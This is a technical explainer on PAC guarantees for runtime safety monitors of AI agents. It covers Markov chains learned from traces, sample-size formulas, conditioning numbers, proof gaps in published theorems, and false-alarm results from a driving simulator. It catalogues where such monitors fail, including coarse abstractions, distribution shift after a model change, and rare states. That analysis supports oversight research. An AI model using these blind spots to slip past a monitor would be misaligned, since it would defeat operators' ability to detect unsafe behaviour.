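# PAC bounds on learned models of AI agent behaviour: what the guarantees cover

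## What a bound on a learned model of an agent claims

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps. A language model or some other controller chooses an action, and the result influences the next choice. Because the choices are partly random, the same agent may complete a task safely on one run and cause an accident on the next. Some safety monitors, which are programs that watch a running agent and warn, re-prompt or halt it, estimate the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state. They compute this estimate from a small probabilistic model learned from recordings of earlier runs. A probably approximately correct (PAC) bound limits how far the estimate may be from the true probability, given the number of runs used to learn the model.

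### A household agent as a Markov chain

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind. For a household robot boiling water, the paper uses the rule that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The raw recording of a run contains camera images, positions and messages, which is far too much to model directly. A designer therefore picks a few true-or-false facts that matter for the rule: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, which covers many concrete situations. A trace is the sequence of states in one run.

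Four abstract states are enough here. In *start* the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen. In *hazard* the stove is on and the agent has stepped out. *Unsafe* means that it has stayed out for more than ten minutes, and *done* that the stove is off, whether the agent turned the knob or switched it off remotely. Suppose that the agent moves between them with these probabilities:

| From | to start | to hazard | to unsafe | to done |
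|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0.1 | – | 0.9 |
| hazard | 0.3 | – | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Such a table defines a discrete-time Markov chain, a model with finitely many states in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In this model, the probabilities of what follows *hazard* are the same regardless of how the agent got there or how often it has been there before.

The risk is the probability of ever reaching a state labelled unsafe from a given starting state. Let x be the risk from *start* and y the risk from *hazard*. The agent can reach *unsafe* from *start* only through *hazard*, which it enters with probability 0.1, so x = 0.1y. From *hazard* it goes straight to *unsafe* with probability 0.2 or back to *start*, where the risk is x again, with probability 0.3, so y = 0.2 + 0.3x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.02 + 0.03x, so x =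 0.02/0.97, or about 0.021, and y is about 0.206. A monitor with this table would compute a risk of 2.1% while the robot stands at the stove and 20.6% once it walks out.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities in the table, so the designer estimates them from traces by counting how often the agent went from one state to another. The result is a learned model. In Wang and colleagues' chain for the stove, for instance, the probability of going from "stove off" to "stove on" is 31/184, or 16.85%. Another batch of traces would have produced slightly different fractions, and so a different risk.

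### Two probabilities in one statement

Write r for the true risk and r̂ for the estimate. A PAC bound is the statement

Pr(|r̂ − r| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here the error ε is the largest difference the bound allows between the estimate and the truth, and δ is the probability that the sample was misleading and the bound is false.

The formula contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The risk r is the share of runs that would end badly over an unlimited number of runs of the agent in its environment, and it does not depend on the recorded data. The outer probability is over the possible batches of recorded runs. Suppose a thousand teams each record their own batch of runs of the same agent under the same conditions and compute their own r̂. If δ is 0.01, we should expect at most about ten teams to get an estimate more than ε away from r, and those teams could not tell from their own data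 that their estimates were that far off.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, define the terms by considering repeated uses of the same procedure. Their field, statistical model checking, estimates a system's properties from random runs. A procedure is "probably" correct if the share of its intervals that contain the true value is at least the confidence level, 1 − δ, and "approximately" correct if the interval is no wider than 2ε. They call a method sound only if it meets these conditions for every possible value of the true probability. Meeting them on average over all values is not enough, because the agent being studied has one particular risk, which is unknown.

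The 99% in a 99% confidence bound is the chance, before any runs are recorded, that the procedure will produce an interval containing the true risk. It is not a forecast for the next run. An agent that fails half the time can have a 99% bound with a tiny ε if enough runs are recorded, and its next run still has a 50% chance of failing. Nor is the 99% the probability that the particular interval in a safety report contains the true risk. Once the data are in, that interval either contains the true risk or does not. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces this misreading to a confusion between what one knows before seeing the data and what one knows afterwards. As *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, giving that one interval a probability also requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption about which risks were plausible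 before the data came in. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misunderstandings of confidence intervals widespread in every population that researchers had examined, including people with long training.

An operator should plan the next run around the upper end of the interval. If the estimated risk is 2%, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, that means planning for a risk of up to 12%. Even then, up to one batch of recordings in twenty will give an estimate that is off by more than ε.

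### How many runs a plain count needs

The simplest estimate uses no Markov chain at all. Let the agent run n times, count the unsafe runs and divide by n. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability r of ending badly, the count follows a binomial distribution, the distribution of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. An inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959 then limits the probability that the estimate lies too high by ε or more to e^(−2nε²). The same limit holds for an estimate that lies too low. Adding the two, requiring that the sum be at most δ and solving for n gives

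n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 184.4, so the count needs 185 runs. Solving the formula for ε gives the error for a given number of runs. Wang and colleagues learned each of their models from 30 traces, and 30 runs give an ε of about 0.25 at the same δ.

Reducing the error margin ε takes far more samples than raising the confidence 1 − δ. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the required number only from 185 to 265, because δ enters the formula through a logarithm, whereas lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it a hundredfold, from 185 to 18,445. This is a problem for safety because the risks that matter are often small. The robot's true risk is 2.1%, and with an ε of 0.1, any estimate from zero to 12% satisfies the bound. Such an estimate cannot separate a tolerable agent from one that leaves the stove unattended in one run in ten.

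The formula gives a wider interval than necessary for small risks because it has to hold for all values of r, including those near one half, where the number of unsafe runs varies most. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the risk at which the probability of seeing the observed number of unsafe runs or fewer has fallen to δ/2. Its lower end is the risk at which the probability of seeing that number or more is δ/2. Three unsafe runs in 30 give a 95% interval from 2.1% to 26.5%, whereas the formula gives 10% plus or minus 25 points. The interval is called exact because its calculation uses no approximation. It contains the true risk at least as often as the stated confidence level, and usually somewhat more often.

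Budde and colleagues recommend the exact interval over the one most textbooks teach first, r̂ ± 1.96√(r̂(1 − r̂)/n), which relies on a bell-curve approximation. They calculated how often each interval contains the true value with 50 runs and a promised level of 90%. The textbook interval fell below 90% for many values of the true probability, while the exact interval never did. The problem is worst near zero. If none of 30 runs was unsafe, the textbook interval shrinks to the single point zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the agent is safe. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies whose inner workings are hidden, uses the exact interval for this reason.

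An agent with risk r gets through n runs without an accident with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For 30 accident-free runs, setting (1 − r)³⁰ equal to δ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on r of 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. This is the one-sided version of the exact interval, which assigns all of δ to the upper end because the concern is underestimating the risk. The two-sided version gives 11.6%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same expression for small drug trials and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because no harm was seen in a few patients. The same caution applies to the robot with the stove. At a true risk of 2.1%, about 54% of all batches of 30 runs would contain no accident. Bringing the upper limit below 1% takes 299 runs without an accident.

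Both calculations hold only under certain conditions on how the runs are produced. Steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, but the runs must be independent, so an agent that keeps a memory from one run to the next breaks the condition. The tasks must also come from a definite distribution. *Lumos* (2025), which certifies systems that contain language models, includes the distribution in the claim: its user specifies a distribution of prompts, draws independently from it and obtains an interval that applies only to that distribution. Finally, the number of runs must be fixed beforehand, or the stopping rule must account for repeated checks of the results. Budde and colleagues point out that it is unsound to recompute the exact interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, because the interval's width and the estimate vary together.

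### The distance from a computed risk to the real one

A plain count gives one number, the risk from the start of a task. Monitoring requires the risk partway through a run, from whatever state the agent has just entered, and the learned Markov chain provides it. Estimating risk through the chain takes more steps than counting, and the estimate can be wrong because of sampling error, a wrong model, or a change in the agent or its environment. A PAC bound covers only the sampling error.

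Sampling error in a learned chain is larger than one would expect from the number of traces, because rare states appear in few of them. Thirty traces of the robot would include about three visits to *hazard* on average, so the three probabilities in the lower row of the table, on which the whole risk depends, would be estimated from about three observations. Small errors in those probabilities can also become larger errors in the calculated risk, and the conditioning number measures by what factor. More traces reduce this error, and a sound bound accounts for what remains.

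More traces cannot correct a wrong model. Suppose that the robot leaves the kitchen to run errands and tends to go out again after an interrupted one. It steps out with probability 0.1 on a fresh task, but with probability 0.6 after coming back. The abstract state *start* does not distinguish the two cases, so a chain learned from unlimited traces would mix them and compute a risk of 2.4% from *start*. That figure is correct for a fresh task, but the true risk for a robot that has just come back is 14.6%, about six times what the monitor displays. Comparing the computed risk with the share of runs that end badly would not reveal the error, because the two agree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own system's guarantee covers estimation errors but not an abstraction that leaves out something relevant.

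This is the normal case for agents that run on language models, because the model reads the whole preceding conversation before each step. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that standard PAC theory does not apply directly to such agents, because the steps of a trace are not independent. The objection is serious for learned transition probabilities, but it does not apply to a count of whole runs that each start afresh. Their other argument, that identical instructions may produce different plans, seems weaker, because identical coin tosses also produce different results and the binomial distribution describes that variation.

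The remaining gap comes from changes made after the traces are recorded. If the developer replaces the robot's language model and the new one steps out of the kitchen with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the risk from *start* rises from 2.1% to 6.6%, and the old robot's traces cannot be used to detect the increase. The same could happen to an unaltered robot if the household had three times as many errands at the front door. Such a difference between the process that produced the traces and the process in deployment is called distribution shift. Bensalem and colleagues hold that the probabilities have to be estimated again from fresh traces after the model is updated or replaced. Even a change of settings can require new estimates. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gives separate 99% intervals for one model and one prompt at two values of the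 temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is.

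## From counted transitions to a bound on risk

To put a PAC bound on a learned chain, we need to know how far errors in the transition probabilities estimated from counts can shift the computed risk. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for this, and is the source of the theorem that Wang and colleagues use for PROBGUARD. The method bounds the error in the probability of events that may take any number of steps, such as ever leaving a lit stove unattended, whereas most earlier work bounded only the errors in individual transition probabilities.

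### What the observer must know beforehand

The method assumes that the true system is a Markov chain, that the observer knows its states, and that the observer can reset it to its starting state. For the robot, a reset means putting it back at the lit stove and clearing its memory of the last attempt. Only the transition probabilities are unknown. The first assumption rules out the case where a Markov chain is the wrong model, so none of the resulting bounds covers the robot whose behaviour depends on an interrupted errand.

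The next choice is which events the bound should cover. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing the order of events along a single run, including very detailed patterns. Bazille and colleagues prove that no learning method can meet a PAC bound for every LTL formula, however many traces it uses, because a long enough formula can magnify any error. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two tools with probability 0.5 each, and the learned chain gives the first tool a probability of 0.51. One LTL formula describes the event that the first tool accounts for more than 50.5% of the first 100,000 choices. Its probability is below 0.1% for the real agent and above 99.9% in the learned chain. If the estimate were more accurate, a longer formula would have the same effect.

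Computation tree logic (CTL) is more limited. Every CTL statement about a run can take the form "the run stays within one set of states until it enters another". Risk is the probability that such a statement is true when the first set contains every state and the second contains the unsafe ones. A chain with finitely many states has only finitely many pairs of sets, so the formulas cannot become ever more detailed, and a single bound can cover them all.

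The bound does not cover statements that contain a probability threshold, such as "the agent enters a state whose risk exceeds 20%". The robot's risk in *hazard* is 20.6%. An estimate of 19.9% would be well within an ε of 0.1 but would change the answer for that state from yes to no. A monitor that halts the agent when its risk exceeds a threshold makes this comparison at every step, so a bound on the risk does not limit how often the monitor halts wrongly.

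### Failure before the next return to the start

The simplest result in the paper, Theorem 3, concerns the probability that a system reaches a failure state before it next returns to its starting state. Engineers use this quantity to calculate the mean time between failures. The theorem assumes that every run eventually does one or the other, so for the robot we let *done* lead back to *start*. Each trace ends at the first return to *start* or at *unsafe*. The estimated transition probabilities are again plain frequencies. With r̂ as the share of traces that ended in failure, the required number of traces is

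n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) · [¼ − (|½ − r̂| − ⅔ε)²]

When r̂ is near one half, the square bracket is close to ¼ and the formula gives nearly the same number of traces as the formula for a plain count. The bracket shrinks as r̂ approaches zero or one. The robot's probability of failing before it returns to *start* is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If r̂ is also 2% and δ is 0.05, an ε of 0.1 requires 59 traces instead of 185, and an ε of 0.01 requires 1,915 instead of 18,445.

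The saving depends on a stopping rule that checks r̂ repeatedly as traces come in. Budde and colleagues warn against repeated checks unless the stopping rule accounts for them. Bazille and colleagues take their rule from earlier work by Massart and Chen and do not prove it again.

The rest of the proof shows that the failure probability in the learned chain is exactly the share of traces that failed. Bazille and colleagues show this by constructing a second set of traces with the same transition frequencies, but it also follows from the counts. Each visit to an intermediate state consists of one arrival and one departure. If 100 traces visit a state 40 times in total, the learned chain, started 100 times, visits it 40 times on average. It also reaches the failure state as many times, on average, as the traces did.

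For this one event, learning a chain takes no more traces than counting failures, but it provides no new information. The argument uses only the counts, so it also holds for agents that are not Markov chains. This is why the errand-running robot's chain gave the correct risk for a fresh task, even though it was wrong by a factor of six for a robot that had just come back.

### Why small transition errors can mean large risk errors

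Monitoring requires an accurate risk estimate for every state, and accurate transition probabilities do not guarantee this. Bazille and colleagues show this with a system that stays in one state for a long time. At each step it moves to a bad state with probability τ, moves to a good state with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Because the two moves are equally likely, the risk is 0.5.

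Let τ be 0.00001, and suppose the learned chain has a probability of 0.000005 for moving to the bad state and 0.000015 for moving to the good one. Each estimate is off by only five millionths, but the learned risk is 0.000005/0.00002, or 0.25, which is half the true value. The risk depends on the ratio between the two exit probabilities, and that ratio is badly wrong in the learned chain. The system stays in its state for 50,000 steps on average, so an error that is negligible in one step has many chances to take effect.

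The result is worse if the traces contain no transition to the bad state, because the transition's frequency and the computed risk are then both zero. For an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the formula above gives 46 visits when applied to the transitions of this one state. The chance of seeing even one exit in 46 visits is about 0.1%.

No method can avoid such errors without some prior knowledge of the system. Some methods assume a lower limit on the smallest transition probability. Bazille and colleagues assume instead that the observer knows the support, the set of transitions with true probability above zero. Knowing the support rules out the estimate of zero but not the estimate of 0.25, so they also need a measure of how much the chain magnifies small errors.

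They call this measure the conditioning. Take a target state, such as *unsafe*, and consider all the other states from which a run can still reach it. While the run is in one of them, its outcome is undecided. The run leaves this undecided set either by reaching the target or by entering a state from which the target is out of reach. Cond is the probability of leaving the set within ℓ steps, taken from the state where that probability is smallest, and ℓ is the smallest number of steps for which Cond is above zero. Now suppose that two chains have the same support, and that in every state the absolute differences between their transition probabilities add up to at most η. Then Theorem 4, which Theorem 5 extends from single target states to sets, gives

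|r̂ − r| ≤ ℓ · η / Cond

The proof divides the runs into stretches of ℓ steps. In the first stretch, differences between the chains add at most ℓη to the error. By the end of each stretch, at least a fraction Cond of the runs still undecided at its start have been decided, and later differences can't affect them. The second stretch therefore adds at most (1 − Cond) times as much as the first, the third at most (1 − Cond)² times as much, and so on, so the total error is at most ℓη/Cond.

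The conditioning number B is the largest value of ℓ/Cond over all possible sets of target states. Bazille and colleagues calculate it with a refined version of Cond, which also leaves out states from which the run is certain to reach the target. The two chains play symmetric roles in the theorem, so one can calculate B from the learned chain without knowing the true one.

In the robot's chain, the undecided states are *start* and *hazard*. The robot leaves this set in one step with probability 0.9 from *start* and 0.7 from *hazard*, so Cond is 0.7 and B is about 1.43. For the system that rarely moves, Cond is 0.00002 and B is 50,000. Its η is 0.00001, so the theorem allows a risk error of 0.5, twice the actual error of 0.25. This factor of two is general because the differences within a state sum to zero, so at most half of their total size can change the risk in one direction.

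### How many visits each state needs

To make sure that the learned chain has the right support, Bazille and colleagues use Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant α to the count of every permitted transition. If a state has k permitted successors, and the traces contain nᵢ departures from it, of which nᵢⱼ lead to state j, the estimate is

p̂ᵢⱼ = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kα)

Their formula for α is nᵢ²ε/(10k² · maxⱼ nᵢⱼ), which keeps the total change from smoothing in each state below ε/10. Suppose the robot's traces contain three visits to *hazard*, of which two led to *done*, one to *start* and none to *unsafe*. With an ε of 0.1, α is 0.005 and the estimated probability of moving to *unsafe* is 0.17%. Smoothing makes the estimate nonzero but cannot make up for the missing data, so the estimate is still far below the true probability of 20%.

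Theorem 6 covers all CTL properties at once. The observer ends each trace when some state appears in it for the second time, resets the system and starts again. The bound holds once every state i has had at least

nᵢ ≥ (1.1B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · maxⱼ [¼ − (|½ − nᵢⱼ/nᵢ| − ⅔ε)²]

visits, where δ′ is δ divided by the number of states with at least two successors. The factor 1.1 allows for the smoothing. B appears squared because a risk error of ε requires transition errors of about ε/B, and the number of observations grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

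For a chain with eight such states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the numbers of visits per state are as follows.

| Transition probabilities in the state | Before the factor (1.1B)² | B = 1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 283 | 343 | 34,278 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 160 | 194 | 19,388 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 82 | 99 | 9,882 |

The formula gives the number of visits a state needs, and a rarely visited state needs many more traces than visits. The robot's chain has only two states with a choice of successor, and the formula requires 532 visits to *hazard*. Since only one trace in ten reaches *hazard*, the observer needs more than 5,000 traces, compared with 185 runs for a plain count at the same ε and δ. In return, the bound covers the risk from every state, including *hazard*.

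The condition is sufficient but far from necessary when B is large. With a B of 50,000, the formula gives about 140 billion visits for the system that rarely moves. Recording 185 exits and counting the bad ones would estimate the same risk in about nine million steps.

Anyone who applies the theorem should also check the printed proof. The formula above, like Theorem 6, uses the largest requirement among a state's successors. An earlier step in the proof instead places the maximum inside the bracket, on |½ − nᵢⱼ/nᵢ|, which selects the successor whose probability is furthest from one half and whose requirement is therefore the smallest.

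In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021) use the version with the maximum inside the bracket. They learn a Markov chain from a neural network's inputs and outputs to test whether its predictions differ between groups. In their example, the network predicts whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, and the chain has five states: a start, two genders and two predictions. For an ε of 0.005 and a δ of 0.05, they report 2,850 traces.

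Their formula takes the maximum over all states, including those to which no transition exists, so the term |½ − nᵢⱼ/nᵢ| is always one half. The formula therefore requires 1,409 visits per state, whatever the probabilities are. If the two genders are sampled equally often, this takes a little over 2,818 traces, in line with the number they report. Theorem 6 would require about 95,700 visits to the start state alone, even without the factor (1.1B)², because each gender follows that state with probability one half. If the network predicted a high income for a fifth of one gender, some 1,400 traces would leave a standard error of about one percentage point, whereas the promised maximum error is half a point.

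Sun and colleagues also leave B out of their theorem, which they apply to both feed-forward and recurrent networks. The omission makes little difference for feed-forward networks, whose chains have no loops, but recurrent networks can produce chains with loops.

The proof by Bazille and colleagues also has two gaps. It uses a union bound, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways the sample could produce a wrong estimate and keeps the total below δ. The sum has only one term per state, although each successor's probability is estimated separately. The proof then applies a limit on the largest deviation in a state to the sum of the deviations, without justification. For states with two or three successors, this second step does not invalidate the final bound, because Theorem 5 allows twice the error it needs to.

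The step fails when a state has many successors. One of the paper's test systems has 200 states, each leading to all 200 with equal probability, and the learning algorithm stopped after about 400 visits per state. Each transition therefore occurred about twice, and the deviations in a state would typically add up to about 0.54, while the proof assumes at most 0.1. A corrected version would divide δ by the number of transitions and set a stricter limit on each deviation, which would require more visits.

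The smoothing constant also needs correcting. Because α grows in proportion to the number of visits, its effect never fades. Suppose the system that rarely moves has a probability of 0.00001 of going to the bad state and 0.00003 of going to the good one, so the true risk is 0.25. With an ε of 0.1, smoothing adds about 0.0011 to each exit probability, which makes them nearly equal. The learned risk settles at about 0.5 however long the recording is. The smoothed chain also has a B of about 440, while the true value is 25,000, so the condition in Theorem 6 is satisfied after about 11 million visits even though the learned risk is still off by 0.25. Calculating α from the smaller transition error ε/(1.1B) would fix this, although B has to be recalculated as α shrinks.

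### What the experiments measured

Bazille and colleagues tested both kinds of learning on five small systems, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The table gives the average number of transitions they had to observe before the algorithm stopped.

| System | States | Transitions in the chain | Observed for one failure property | Observed for all CTL properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 191 | 1,463 |
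| 2 | 3 | 7 | 991 | 4,159 |
| 3 | 30 | 900 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| 4 | 64 | 204 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
| 5 | 200 | 40,000 | 18,335 | 79,823 |

In four of the systems, covering all CTL properties took between three and eight times as many observations as covering one failure property. System 4 took about 1,350 times as many. It models nine components that fail and are repaired, and the state in which all nine are broken almost never occurs. Bounding the risk of everything that could happen after such a breakdown requires many visits to that state, whereas the failure property requires none, because the state's absence from the traces is evidence that it is rare. The long recording for System 4 was so slow that it was run only once, whereas the other figures are averages over 100 repetitions. System 4 is probably the closest of the five to an AI agent's safety monitor, because a monitor is most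 useful in states that a reliable agent seldom enters.

They also tested how often the bound holds, with 1,000 repetitions on each of the two three-state systems. The learned failure probability was within ε of the true one 999 times on one system and 995 times on the other, compared with the guaranteed 950. This supports the bound for a single failure property, but it doesn't test the claim about all CTL properties, where the gaps in the proof matter.

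The number of runs needed to learn a model for a single property does not depend on the number of states. Bazille and colleagues calculated how many runs were needed for standard test models with up to 1,719 trillion states, with an ε of 0.01 and a δ of 0.001. Two families of models needed 506 runs each. A third needed about 38,000, because its property has a probability of one half, the value that takes the most runs to estimate. Covering all CTL properties of these models is infeasible, because the runs would have to visit every state repeatedly.

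### One long run instead of many short ones

All of these results rely on resets. An agent that answers customers for months without a reset produces one long sequence, in which each step depends on the one before. We can still count its transitions, but the accuracy of the counts depends on how quickly the chain mixes, meaning how soon its current state becomes nearly independent of its starting state. If the agent works in one mode for weeks before switching to another, a recording of 10,000 steps may contain only the first mode.

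Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, showed how long a single sequence must be to learn the transition probabilities from it. The required length depends on the chain's spectral gap, which is larger when the chain mixes faster, and on the share of time the chain spends in its least visited state. They also proved a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors, so no other method could do much better in general. If the robot with the stove starts a new task after each one ends, its least visited state is *unsafe*, where it spends about 1% of its steps.

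In practice, neither quantity is known. Karagulyan and Alquier (2026), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, estimate the mixing speed from the same recording. Their bound limits the average error of a predictor, even one chosen after seeing the data. It uses the pseudo-spectral gap, a version of the spectral gap that also suits chains that behave differently when run backwards. The bound's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the product of this gap and the number of steps. With a gap of 0.01, 10,000 steps give a bound about as tight as 100 independent observations would.

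Earlier bounds required the user to assume a value for the mixing speed. Karagulyan and Alquier point out that if a user assumes a gap of at least 0.1, the guarantee is false when the real gap is 0.05 and needlessly wide when it is 0.9. Estimating the gap avoids this assumption. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2019) also avoids it, by estimating the mixing time directly. However, the probability that the estimated gap is accurate depends on the true gap and on how rarely the chain visits its rarest state, so it is hard to state an exact δ for a given recording. Karagulyan, Kasprzak and Alquier extend the estimate to continuous states in *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains* (2026), but they acknowledge that the resulting confidence intervals are no longer strictly valid for every sample size.

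Karagulyan and Alquier bound how often a predictor is wrong on average, and Wolfer and Kontorovich bound the error in the transition probabilities. Neither result directly bounds the probability of reaching *unsafe*, and to get that bound one would still have to multiply the transition error by B. Both results also assume that the chain keeps returning to all of its states, but an agent does this only if someone restarts it after an accident. An operator who can restart the agent after every task, with nothing carried over in its memory, can record the tasks as separate traces and does not need to know the mixing speed.

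## A driving system and the question of which probability is bounded

Besides household agents, Wang and colleagues tested PROBGUARD on a car in a driving simulator. An operator can reset the simulator after every run, which makes it a good source of separate traces. The simulated car runs on Apollo, an open-source self-driving platform. Apollo's planning and control software sets the speed and steering without a language model. The runs still differ because a generator varies the traffic around the car. The monitor works as it does for the robot, with a Markov chain learned from 30 traces.

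### A time limit as an unsafe state

Many traffic rules contain time limits. One rule in the experiment requires the car's speed to fall below 0.5 km/h within two time steps when the light ahead is yellow and a stop line is near. The current state of a Markov chain is not enough to check this rule, because it shows that the light is yellow but not how long the car has had to react.

The program that turns recordings into traces solves the problem with a countdown, which it sets to two when the light is yellow and the stop line is near. It lowers the countdown by one at each step and cancels it if the car slows down in time. If the countdown runs out first, the program labels the state as a violation. Breaking the rule then means reaching a labelled state, as it does for the robot that leaves the stove on. An earlier version of the paper, which appeared in 2025 under the name Pro2Guard, similarly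 checked the last 100 time steps for a violation and stored the result as another true-or-false fact.

The label shows that time has run out, but an accurate risk also depends on how much time is left. Suppose a rule allows three seconds to brake. A car still moving at full speed with 0.1 seconds left will almost certainly violate the rule, while a car with 2.9 seconds left will probably brake in time. Unless the abstract state includes the remaining time, the monitor assigns both cars the same risk. At ten steps a second, including it would require about 30 versions of each affected state, each with its own data. The PAC bound does not cover the error from leaving it out.

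### Warning times and false alarms

The monitor raises an alarm when the computed probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.3 triggers an alarm when the risk exceeds 70%, and 0.7 triggers one when it exceeds 30%. At 0.3, the longest warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation, and none of the safe traces set off an alarm. At 0.5, 75% of the safe traces set off an alarm. At 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but every safe trace set off an alarm.

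One test scenario shows how this happens. The car turns left at a junction and may collide with an oncoming vehicle that has the right of way. The table gives the collision risks that Wang and colleagues computed for three abstract states, and the thresholds at which each would set off an alarm.

| Situation | Computed risk | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing with right of way ahead, speed below 0.5 km/h | 47.15% | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |
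| Nothing with right of way ahead, speed above 0.5 km/h | 41.58% | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| Vehicle with right of way ahead, speed above 0.5 km/h | 56.78% | no alarm | alarm | alarm |

At 0.7, the alarm goes off as soon as the car enters any of these states, whatever happens afterwards. The length of the warning then depends mostly on how long the run lasts. An operator who gets the same warning on every run learns nothing from it.

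False alarms of this kind can occur even when the computed risk is correct. If the true risk in a state is 41.58%, about 58 of every 100 runs that pass through it will end safely, and each of them counts as a false alarm at a threshold of 0.7. More traces would improve the risk estimate but would not reduce the number of false alarms.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing agent safety, instead describes the PAC guarantee as a bound on the accuracy of the warnings, relating the number of traces to the probability of a false alarm. The driving results do not support that reading, because the false-alarm rate went from 0% to 100% as the threshold changed. The guarantee limits the error in the computed risk, and the operator's threshold then determines how many safe runs set off an alarm. The survey is more cautious about whether the results generalise,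 rating the certainty of the evidence very low because it comes from only two domains.

The 0% is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate if it comes from few safe traces. If there were 20, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and with 100 it could still be as high as 3%.

The thresholds behind the warning times also changed between versions of the paper. The 2025 version set them on the risk instead of the probability of staying safe, and it lists both 15.84 and 38.66 seconds under a risk threshold of 0.3. At a risk threshold of 0.7, only one of its seven scenarios produced any warning, 0.35 seconds before a collision. A safety threshold of 0.3 is the same as a risk threshold of 0.7, so the change of scale alone cannot explain the difference between the earlier and later results. Either the models or test runs changed too, or one version mislabels its thresholds.

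### Why the bound for every state is out of reach

Wang and colleagues' theorem for their monitor covers the risk from every state, and the number of visits it requires grows with the square of the conditioning number B. In the driving models, the probability of staying in the same abstract state from one step to the next exceeds 99.9%, while other transitions have probabilities below 0.00001. This puts B between 10⁷ and 10⁸, so the multiplier (1.1B)² is at least 10¹⁴.

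With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and eight states that have more than one possible successor, the formula gives about 72 visits to such a state before the multiplier is applied. The multiplier raises this to close to 9 × 10¹⁵ visits. At ten steps a second, the car would have to spend about 28 million years in that one state.

The proof in the paper's appendix makes the requirement even larger. It divides ε by B inside the formula and also multiplies the result by B², so B enters to the fourth power and the multiplier exceeds 10²⁸. Only one of these corrections is necessary. The bound is still safe, since the error overstates the data required.

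B can be this large even when no single transition is as rare as one in ten million. Suppose the car leaves one state with probability 0.001 per step, then leaves a second state with probability 0.0001 per step, after which the outcome is decided. The probability that this takes just two steps is 0.001 × 0.0001, or 10⁻⁷. B is the number of steps divided by this probability, which is 20 million. But the outcome takes only 11,000 steps on average to be decided, and a bound based on that average would have a multiplier of about 10⁸.

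Recording only the changes of state would help far more. A designer can drop the repeated steps because how long the car stays in a state doesn't affect whether it ever reaches a violation. In the example, both moves then have probability 1 and B falls from 20 million to 2. The formula would require about 1,370 departures from each state, or around 17 days of simulated driving. Dropping repeated steps works less well in stop-and-go traffic, where the car may switch between undecided states many times before reaching an outcome. It also removes the information needed to compute the risk within a fixed time, such as the next ten seconds.

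The rare transitions are a problem for the estimates as well as the bound, because few recordings would contain them. If each trace lasts 60 seconds, at ten steps a second, 30 traces contain 18,000 steps. Even if the car spent every step in the state where the transition starts, a transition with a probability of 0.00001 would appear at least once in only about 16% of such sets of 30 traces. With five-minute traces, it would appear in about 59%.

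On the same assumption, an estimate below 0.00001 must come from Laplace smoothing, because a transition that occurs even once in 18,000 steps has an estimated probability of at least about 0.00006. B then depends on the smoothing constant that the designer chose. Making the constant ten times smaller could make B about ten times larger without any change in the car or the traces.

### The fallback and the risk from the current state

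The bound for every state is infeasible here, so Wang and colleagues instead use frequency estimation, which takes the counted fractions without smoothing. They say this requires 185 to 1,016 traces. A plain count needs 185 runs for an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05. With 1,016 runs, its ε is about 0.043 at the same δ.

The match with a plain count follows from Theorem 3 of Bazille and colleagues, which underlies the fallback. Under this theorem, the learned chain's risk of failing before it next returns to the initial state equals the share of traces that failed. If the car's arrival is treated as a return to the start, the theorem bounds the risk at the beginning of a run. The monitor uses a different probability, the risk from the car's current state.

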